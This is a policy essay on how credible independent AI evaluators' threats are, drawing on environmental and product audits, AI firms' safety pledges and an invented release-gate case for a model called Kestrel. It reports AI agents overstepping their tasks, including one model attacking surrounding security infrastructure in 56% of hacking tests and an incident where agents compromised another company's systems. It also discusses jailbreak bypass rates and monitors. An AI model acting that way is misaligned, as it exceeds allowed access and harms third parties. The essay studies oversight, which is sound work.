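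Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but companies outside the programme made the faster progress after 1989.

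King and Lenox think that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one, which took some pressure off the careless. Another possible explanation is that members reported their early emissions more honestly than non-members, which would have made them look worse at the start. Toxic emissions are also only one of the things the codes cover.

The industry later added outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its defenders said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that third parties now verified a mandatory security programme. King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

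Some kinds of legal pressure can make promises more reliable. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Factories were more likely to keep that promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when no explicit threat of punishment had prompted it. Factories with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

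An AI developer's record is part of the evidence for whether it will keep a promise to correct whatever an evaluator finds. The promise is less credible if the company has broken earlier ones or made this one to end a public dispute.

### Who pays the auditor and who picks it

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

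Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something different. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
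- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than readings far below it. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied.

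The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on public policy. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for large violations, so these plants also had the most to fear. The regulator used its penalties surprisingly often. Better audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

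Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect each would be weak alone. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who wants the plant to hire it again has a reason to be lenient even if somebody repeats them. J-PAL reports that in 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software that gives neither officials nor auditors any say in who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price for audits.

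Frontier AI evaluation could use much of the system used for textile mills. Developers would pay into a fund, a public body would draw an evaluator by lot from a qualified list, and a second evaluator would repeat one in five tests without warning. The lottery is harder to run for AI because few organisations can do the work and they need weeks to learn one developer's systems. A developer and an evaluator that wanted people to believe their results could add repeat tests to their next contract without any new law.

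In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked at auditing in nine high-risk industries and similarly worry that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, and that private firms under public oversight do governance audits, security audits and black-box tests. Their case studies describe how industries divide the work but don't measure which division works best, so the Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that selection and payment matter.

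### What an evaluator has to lose

Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) is a formal model of when a paid certifier stays honest. A producer knows how good its product is, but buyers don't. The producer pays a certifier to test the product and announce the result. If the product is bad, the producer can also offer a bribe for a good certificate. Buyers trust the certifier until a product it certified turns out to be bad, and after that the certifier's certificates are worthless. The certifier therefore has to weigh a bribe against all the future income it would lose.

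In a simplified version, the certifier makes a profit of π a year and values each year's income at δ times the income of the year before. It refuses a bribe *B* as long as

*B* < π × δ / (1 − δ)

If an evaluator makes $2 million a year and δ is 0.9, its future business is worth $18 million, and it will refuse any bribe worth less than that. In frontier AI, the bribe would rarely be cash, but it could be a long contract or exclusive early access. In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer stood to gain $40 million by releasing its model immediately, so it could afford to offer more than $18 million.

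In Strausz's model, honest certification requires high fees, possibly higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible, because a badly paid certifier has little to lose by lying. Competition that makes audits cheaper can therefore make them less honest. The cheap audits in Gujarat fit this well. The model also implies that one large certifier is more likely to be honest than several small ones, since it risks more future business each time it lies.

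All of this depends on buyers finding out that a pass was false. A dangerous model might do no visible harm for years, or do harm that nobody can trace to it. If the chance of anyone discovering a false pass were only one in four, the evaluator's expected loss would fall from $18 million to $4.5 million. Repeat tests raise the chance of discovery before an accident happens.

An industry can keep developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator without giving one evaluator a monopoly. A developer can't shop around among even ten evaluators if they are assigned by lot, but it can with only two if it is free to dismiss the first. To judge whether an evaluator would carry out a threatened sanction, an outsider needs to know whether the developer can leave its evaluator and whether it would have to give a reason.

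Evaluators can still have bad incentives when developers don't pay them, because a government can pay them for the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem. AI companies choose to be safe or reckless, and private regulators choose how much to invest in detection. Over time, both tend to copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

Suppose the government pays private regulators a bounty for each reckless company they catch. If the regulators are good at this, companies behave safely, so the regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. They then stop investing in detection, and recklessness becomes profitable again. Bova and colleagues would instead pay private regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Similarly, under the July FRONTIER Act bill, an IVO can lose its licence for approving an inadequately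 protected model.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on real regulators, so it is better for spotting a bad incentive than for predicting how much damage the incentive will do. Its recommended scheme also needs someone who can discover what the private regulator missed. Two well-known failures show what can happen when that discovery comes late.

### PIP and Ali Enterprises

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was its notified body and assessed its quality system from 1997. PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

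TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times over about ten years. It announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial materials. It didn't test the implants or check the company's purchasing records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The regulator stopped sales, TÜV Rheinland withdrew its approval, and the company collapsed. A French court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud. Withdrawing the certificate so late cost TÜV Rheinland nothing and did not protect the women who already had implants.

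TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and courts spent years deciding how far that excused it. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. French courts ruled against TÜV Rheinland, then for it, then against it again. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that it had been negligent, and it faces compensation claims from thousands of women. It is still a notified body. European law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit to device makers at least once every five years.

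The other failure was in Pakistan, where a fire on 11 September 2012 killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi whose main customer was the German discount chain KiK. Barred windows and locked exits trapped the workers. About three weeks earlier RINA, the Italian company that had also certified the tanker *Erika*, had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers fire safety. RINA had left the inspection to a local subcontractor.

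A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that extortionists had started the fire. The ruling complicates the question of the owners' responsibility, but it does little to excuse the certifier, because a fire inspection is supposed to check that the exits work, and an inspector can do that by trying the doors.

RINA denied responsibility and paid the victims nothing. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay them and their families just over $5 million. Victims' groups then brought a complaint against RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation in Italy produced a draft settlement that would have required RINA to pay $400,000, but RINA declined to sign it.

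TÜV Rheinland looked at what its client had prepared, RINA relied on somebody else's visit, and neither expected anyone to repeat the work. This can explain their failures without assuming that either took a bribe. The threat of a lawsuit did little to make them more careful, since the Paris judgment came eleven years after the fraud ended. A manager deciding whether to pay for a surprise inspection next month gives more weight to its immediate cost than to a judgment years away.

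An AI evaluation that looks thorough on paper can have the same weakness. An outsider should ask whether the evaluator tested the version the developer planned to release, whether the developer knew the date and the tasks beforehand, and who selected the internal records that the evaluator read.

### Why kosher certification works

Kosher certification in America seems to work even though food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as meeting Jewish dietary law. The trade was once notoriously corrupt. In 1925 New York officials estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. The law professor Timothy Lytton argues in *Kosher* (2013) that private agencies have since built one of the more reliable inspection systems in the American food industry. Five large agencies certify most of the market, and the Orthodox Union is the biggest.

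Shoppers can't taste whether food is kosher, just as the users of an AI model can't tell whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Lytton thinks kosher certification works anyway because a core of observant customers cares a great deal, follows news of mistakes, and stops trusting agencies that make too many. Agencies depend on their reputation for business, and a careless one can lose it quickly.

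The agencies also rely on each other's certifications. A biscuit certified by one agency may contain oils and flavourings certified by several others, so an agency that accepts a rival's sloppy work risks its own reputation. It can refuse ingredients the rival has approved, which hurts the rival's clients and eventually the rival. Each agency therefore has a commercial reason to check its competitors' standards, even without a government order. The inspectors also tend to share a religious commitment, and they answer to the agency instead of the food company.

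Kosher certification agencies have been willing to threaten important clients. In 2008 Iowa charged the owner and managers of Agriprocessors, then the country's largest kosher slaughterhouse, with child labour offences. The Orthodox Union said it would withdraw its certification unless the company found new management, and Agriprocessors appointed a new chief executive within weeks. The company was also under pressure from prosecutors, so the change can't be attributed to the certifier's threat alone.

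Lytton relies mainly on history and interviews, which make a weaker case than a measured error rate like the one in Gujarat. But his explanation suggests an approach AI evaluators could copy. Someone who certifies an AI agent for customer service has to rely on other people's tests of the underlying model. If certifiers such as the AI Underwriting Company refused to certify agents built on a poorly evaluated model, the model's developer would lose business, and the evaluator that had passed it too easily would lose clients.

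AI evaluators would find it harder to get customers as devoted as those who rely on kosher certification. People who keep kosher believe a false certificate harms them personally. A company that buys access to an AI model mostly wants it to be capable and cheap, and would bear only a tiny share of the harm if a stranger used the same model to make a weapon. Insurers' incentives are closer to those of kosher consumers, at least for the losses they cover.

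### What AI companies did with earlier promises

AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check some of them. That year the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The first commitment was to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

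Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

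These scores measure public evidence, and a company might guard its weights well without describing how. Some of the eleven also did little model development, so the commitment suited them poorly. But the White House had created no way to monitor the promises, so the public could not distinguish a company that kept quiet about good security from one that had none. Responsible Care also lacked a way to monitor companies' promises.

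At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations signed up just before the deadline.

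By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have done much better with methods already in use.

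The details matter more than the total scores when judging whether a threatened sanction would be carried out. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions, including whether to pause development. An evaluator can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. It was also unclear who could make the final decision or veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its safeguards together.

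Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The index, from a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute, covers nine companies and gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, so another panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, which failed, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. The changes to the pause commitments are easier to confirm than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

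Bad scores have been almost the only sanction for breaking these promises. The scores may have had some effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first and that more than half now complete it. But completing a survey is a modest concession, and the rise in responses coincided with the retreat from pausing.

The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and for sharing alerts about serious incidents, but it has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).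 A signatory that decides outside testing isn't appropriate can skip it without breaking the agreement. The alerts are more promising because an evaluator could compare them with incidents it learned about during its own work.

### Applying the checks to AI evaluators

The table compares METR's work on Anthropic with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and with an IVO under the July FRONTIER Act bill.

| Check | METR's reviews of Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | IVO under the July bill |
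|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR has a policy of taking no payment from developers for evaluations | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Can the developer change evaluator after a bad result? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | The developer; others can ask whether the certificate is valid | The government in full, the public in redacted form |
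| Who checks the evaluator | Nobody with formal authority | An accreditation body | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Has it used the sanction? | Yes, METR published criticism several times in 2026 | No known withdrawal from a frontier developer | Not yet law |

METR has the best record of publishing criticism, and Anthropic gave it more access despite that criticism. Developers should expect METR to publish again. But this record is little evidence of whether METR would go to court or to a regulator against a company's wishes, because it hasn't had to.

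Apart from money, METR's advisory work is a weak point in its independence. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that it offers to help AI companies with their safety policies and has drafted example frameworks. It describes the drafts as illustrations, not recommendations. Still, if a developer adopted much of one, METR could later be judging the company against text that METR wrote. To address this, METR could list in each review any advice it had given the company on the policy concerned.

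ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles the old Gujarat system in several ways, including that the client picks and pays the accredited auditor. The July bill is stronger because the government could revoke an IVO's licence, but the Under Secretary would need staff who can repeat tests to find what an IVO had missed.

An outsider doesn't need a precise value for *e* to use any of this. Rearranging the first condition for a credible threat gives the lowest probability at which the developer would give way:

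*e* > *G* / (*b* × *C*)

With the starting figures of the invented case (*G* = $40 million, *C* = $100 million, *b* = 0.6), the evaluator would have to be more than 67% likely to act. That would be hard to believe if the developer pays the evaluator and can replace it, nobody repeats the evaluator's work, and the evaluator has never sanctioned a large client. If customers' contracts raised *b* to 0.9, the threshold would fall to about 44%, which an evaluator with METR's record of publishing might well exceed.

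The signatories of September's White House accord are due to hire their external auditors by the end of this month. A firm's good reputation will be little evidence of whether it would act on a bad result. Journalists, customers and members of Congress should ask each company how it can end the auditor's contract, what the auditor may publish without the company's consent, and whether anyone will repeat part of the auditor's work. If a company won't disclose those terms, it is safest to assume that its auditor can only advise it.

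## A worked example of a release gate for a dangerous model

Kestrel is an invented model whose developer plans to start selling access through its own servers in 20 days. An outside evaluator has just found that Kestrel, with its safeguards switched off, can break into a well-defended company network without human help. With the safeguards on, testers get past the filter in 6% of their attempts. As in the earlier invented case, a two-month delay would cost the developer $40 million, or about $5 million a week.

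Day 0 is the day of the finding, and the launch is planned for Day 20. The evaluator's first steps are the same whatever the law says. By Day 2 it has reproduced the result, recorded the exact version it tested and sent a report to the board member named in its contract. It asks the developer to bring the bypass rate below 1% before the launch.

### A private contract only

Suppose the contract is a good one. The evaluator can retest the model and publish its conclusions 14 days after the developer receives the report, but it can't veto the release.

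- Day 4: The developer disputes the finding. The simulated network had no security staff watching it, and real staff might have noticed the attack. The evaluator can concede this without changing its request, because the 6% bypass rate has nothing to do with the network.
- Day 9: The developer adds a second filter and offers a retest.
- Day 12: Testers get past the new filter in 9 of 300 attempts, or 3%.
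- Day 13: The developer proposes to launch on time and fix the rest afterwards. The evaluator suggests launching on time for vetted security teams only.
- Day 16: If the developer refuses, the evaluator publishes the bypass rate and the correction it asked for, but not the technique.
- Day 20: The developer decides whether to launch.

The reply on Day 13 is the hardest to answer, because the developer has made a real improvement and can say so in public. Three more weeks of work would cost it $15 million. A developer that cares only about money will wait only if it expects the published finding to cost more than that.

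A shorter comment period would give customers more than four days to react, but the evaluator would then have to publish before the retest. If its contract allows, the evaluator can also tell the Commerce Department, which might press the developer to wait. Officials may already have Kestrel, because the voluntary federal review lasts 30 days and a developer taking part would have submitted the model ten days before the finding.

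### California's present law

In California the evaluator can also point to the developer's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the developer to follow. Suppose this framework rules out releasing a model with Kestrel's abilities until outside testing shows that the safeguards work.

On Day 3 the evaluator saves a dated copy of the framework and tells the developer that launching would break it. The evaluator could also write to the Attorney General, but the developer won't have broken this promise until it launches. Even then, SB 53 provides for a civil penalty but not a halt.

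The developer's easiest way out is to rewrite the framework. If it loosens the promise on Day 12, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so the public might not see them until Day 42, about three weeks after the launch. The Attorney General could argue that the old promise still applied on Day 20 because nobody outside the company had seen the new one, but a court would have to settle that. The evaluator should therefore ask on Day 3 for written confirmation that the developer won't change the framework before launch. A refusal would strongly suggest that the developer plans to change it.

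SB 53 also makes the failure harder to hide. The developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it launches the model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A materially false or misleading account would be a separate violation. But the developer writes the summary, and customers may not see it until Kestrel is on sale.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a fifth of what a one-week delay would cost. SB 813 doesn't change this, because its assessments are voluntary and the state has until 2028 to write its procedures for designating evaluators.

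### The FRONTIER Act, if it were law

Now suppose Congress had enacted the July 2026 bill, the system was fully running, the evaluator was licensed as an IVO, and the developer was large enough to need one.

The bill's ordinary procedure is too slow for a 20-day countdown. If the IVO reports on Day 0 that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the developer has until Day 7 to answer, and the IVO has until Day 14 to judge the answer. The developer then has until Day 21, the day after the launch, to send its answer and the IVO's judgment to the Under Secretary. If the IVO takes the full week allowed for its first report, this deadline moves to Day 28. Officials would know about the failure from the first report, but they might not learn before the launch whether the developer had fixed it.

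The emergency procedure is faster. If the IVO concludes on Day 0 that Kestrel poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary by Day 3. The developer will probably reply that Kestrel's benefits to security teams outweigh the risk, which is the bill's own test. The Secretary has no deadline, but a prompt one might act like this:

- Day 6: The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the filter.
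- Day 10: The filter still fails, so the Secretary issues a provisional order against general release. It can last until Day 55.
- Day 20: The launch date passes. This is also the developer's last day to ask for a hearing.
- Day 24: Kestrel passes a retest, and the developer applies to have the order lifted.
- Day 38: The Secretary must have answered by now. If the answer is yes, Kestrel launches 18 days late, at a cost of about $13 million.

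An order can be limited to particular users, so vetted security teams could start using Kestrel on Day 20 while everyone else waited. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary can also make a release conditional on specified safeguards. The order must state the criteria for lifting it, so the developer would know what to fix.

A developer that launched anyway could owe up to $10 million a day, twice what it gains from a week's head start. The Attorney General could go to court before the launch. The court must require compliance if the government shows that the developer is about to break the order, even without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

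If the Secretary does nothing by Day 20, the developer can launch. The public might not see the IVO's report, because the bill requires publication of regular reports but not of special reports triggered by new information. An IVO would still need a contract that gives it the right to publish.

| Arrangement | Who can delay the launch | For how long | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract only | The developer | As long as it chooses | The evaluator publishes on Day 16 and Kestrel launches on Day 20 |
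| California's present law | The developer | As long as it chooses | The same, with a possible penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | The Commerce Secretary, after the IVO's referral | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Up to $10 million a day, a court order, and possible prison for wilful violations |

### Internal use, published weights and late discovery

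Suppose first that the developer keeps Kestrel for its own staff. The evaluator then has no launch date to plan around, and under a private contract it may not know that the model is in use. The main danger also shifts from misuse by customers to the possibility that someone steals the model, or that it attacks other systems while doing its work.

A bypass rate is little evidence about the second danger, so the evaluator also needs to test whether Kestrel stays within its assigned task. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a test, based on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. The researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and the newer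 GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test itself and had trained the newer model to respect such limits.

California would learn about risks from internal use slowly, because SB 53 has developers send the state a summary of their assessments about every three months. The FRONTIER Act would make the most difference here, because the IVO's duties and the Secretary's emergency powers both cover internal use. The Secretary could order the developer to stop using Kestrel before the model had any customers.

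Next, suppose the developer plans to release Kestrel's weights on Day 20. Retesting the filter is now pointless, since anyone who downloads the model can remove it. The evaluator has to ask the developer to delay the release until defenders are ready, or to cancel it. Under a contract or California law, the evaluator can only try to persuade the developer and publish its findings, which would also tell attackers what to download.

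Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have 17 days between the referral and the launch. A later order would cover fine-tuned or compressed versions of Kestrel and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained largely on Kestrel's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them. But a stranger who had already downloaded the weights would still have a working copy. Contracts should therefore require much longer notice for publishing weights than for an ordinary launch, perhaps 90 days, so that a slow authority has time to act.

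Finally, suppose the evaluator finds the bypass after Kestrel is on sale. This happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users because of a reported bypass.

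Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. It still trained a new filter, which it reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let the model back in stages, first allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use the related Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

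An evaluator that finds a bypass in a model already on sale should first ask the developer to switch off the affected function within a day or two, and publish only afterwards. SB 53's incident reporting would probably not cover the finding if nobody had been hurt. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would still apply. A limited order would be more useful after a launch than before one, because a total shutdown would interrupt customers who already depend on the model.

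### Between release and a ban

Developers used several intermediate outcomes in 2026. Anthropic gave the clearest example of restricting a model to vetted users when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

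Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these users had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June, when Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October the company opened a wider scheme with three levels of access for security professionals. Restricting access was therefore much more useful than a ban would have been. But Anthropic chose the users and set the security requirements itself, so outsiders had to trust its vetting.

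On 2 June Anthropic also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general access to abilities like these, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, which Bove describes as having the same underlying capabilities with more guardrails. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards in that week, or it may have accepted a lower standard than its earlier wording implied. An independent evaluator with a fixed threshold could have told the public which of these had happened.

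OpenAI combined restricted access with reduced capability and closer monitoring. In August it warned that GPT-6 Astra might be its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. One way for a model to qualify is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it attached these conditions:

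- A small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first. Security teams would follow, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Everyone else would get a model trained to refuse more. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk would face stricter refusals.
- Automatic monitors would read the model's reasoning and actions, and stop work that looked unauthorised.

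The 91.5% figure isn't directly comparable with Kestrel's bypass rate because it covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI runs separate filters on top. Since the model failed to refuse 8.5% of these requests, an evaluator would want the rate for the whole system.

Private testing supported OpenAI's view that the model was a large step up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that require finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on the hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

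AISI, a British government body, later gave the models a different kind of test, using a simulated company network it had built called Zero Energy, with good defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for both models.

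These results don't settle whether either model was safe to release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses that AISI tested the models with safeguards disabled. A release gate needs to measure both what a model can do without safeguards and how often people get past them. AISI's findings also reached the public late. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published on 1 December.

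For Kestrel, the evaluator could offer OpenAI's conditions as a compromise on Day 13. It should ask to check them after launch as well, by testing the monitors without warning and auditing a sample of the vetted accounts. Otherwise the developer could relax the conditions a month later, when fewer people are paying attention.

### What limits the gate

Thorough testing can use up most of a 20-day countdown. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so ten consecutive runs of that length would take nearly 18 days. An evaluator with enough money and computers can shorten this by running several copies of the network at once. It also needs a network that is still hard enough. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but the models solved it the first time it was used.

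Few organisations can do this work. *Check Before Launch* (2026), written by Sexton for the think tank Third Way, puts the budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently worried about a shortage of private evaluators too. The duty to hire an IVO would not begin until the government had licensed one that could take on a client, and Congress would get a yearly report on whether there were enough IVOs.

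Disputes are likely even when the test is good. The Zero Energy models had extra starting access because of a setup error, and nobody was actively defending the network. A developer facing an expensive delay would use both facts to dispute the result. The contract could name a second evaluator in advance and give it five days to repeat the disputed part while the launch stays on hold. For Kestrel, the second evaluator would need to repeat only the attempts on the filter, which is much quicker than repeating the network test.

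Wrongly blocking a safe model would hurt defenders as well as its developer. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone, many of those 10,000 flaws might still be unknown. A short delay would do less harm than that number suggests, though, because Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and patching flaws, not finding them. Safeguards can also block too much. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An evaluator that measures only successful attacks will push developers towards filters like these, so it should also report the rate of false alarms.

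A rival may release a similar model while Kestrel is waiting. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* had already reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities. Once an equally capable model is on sale with weak safeguards, holding Kestrel back prevents much less harm, but it still leaves attackers with one fewer model to try. Giving defenders a head start of even a few weeks also lets them patch the most important systems.

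The FRONTIER Act would leave this open to dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", and Kestrel's developer could say that the rival had already made such help available to everyone. The evaluator could answer that the bill separately excludes information people can find elsewhere, but only if the source isn't another AI model of this kind. That suggests the drafters didn't want developers to justify a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier one, and they should say so in the definition itself.

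### Whether vetting should be mandatory

Sexton argues that powerful AI models should have to pass a review before release, as medicines do. Developers can submit models to CAISI voluntarily, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* lists agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary review, perhaps just when it expects to fail.

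Sexton also thinks the June shutdown shows what happens without a fixed procedure. Another company found a bypass and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety testing. Those officials acted only against Anthropic's models, and he doubts they would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way. Anthropic objected to the directive but supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

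The June case is weaker evidence for vetting before release than it first appears. Two governments had already tested Fable 5 extensively, so it might well have passed a mandatory review, and the bypass would still have come to light three days later. A statute could have helped afterwards by setting out how serious a bypass must be before officials can withdraw a model.

Sexton acknowledges the objections that an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years while developers release new models every few months, and that a president could use a veto to punish a company for other reasons. Private evaluators might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but they would find it harder to get classified information and could end up approving models automatically if developers pay them. In May, some officials preferred a weaker system in which the government would see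 new models first but could not block them. Parts of the industry also resisted the audit and data-sharing duties in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

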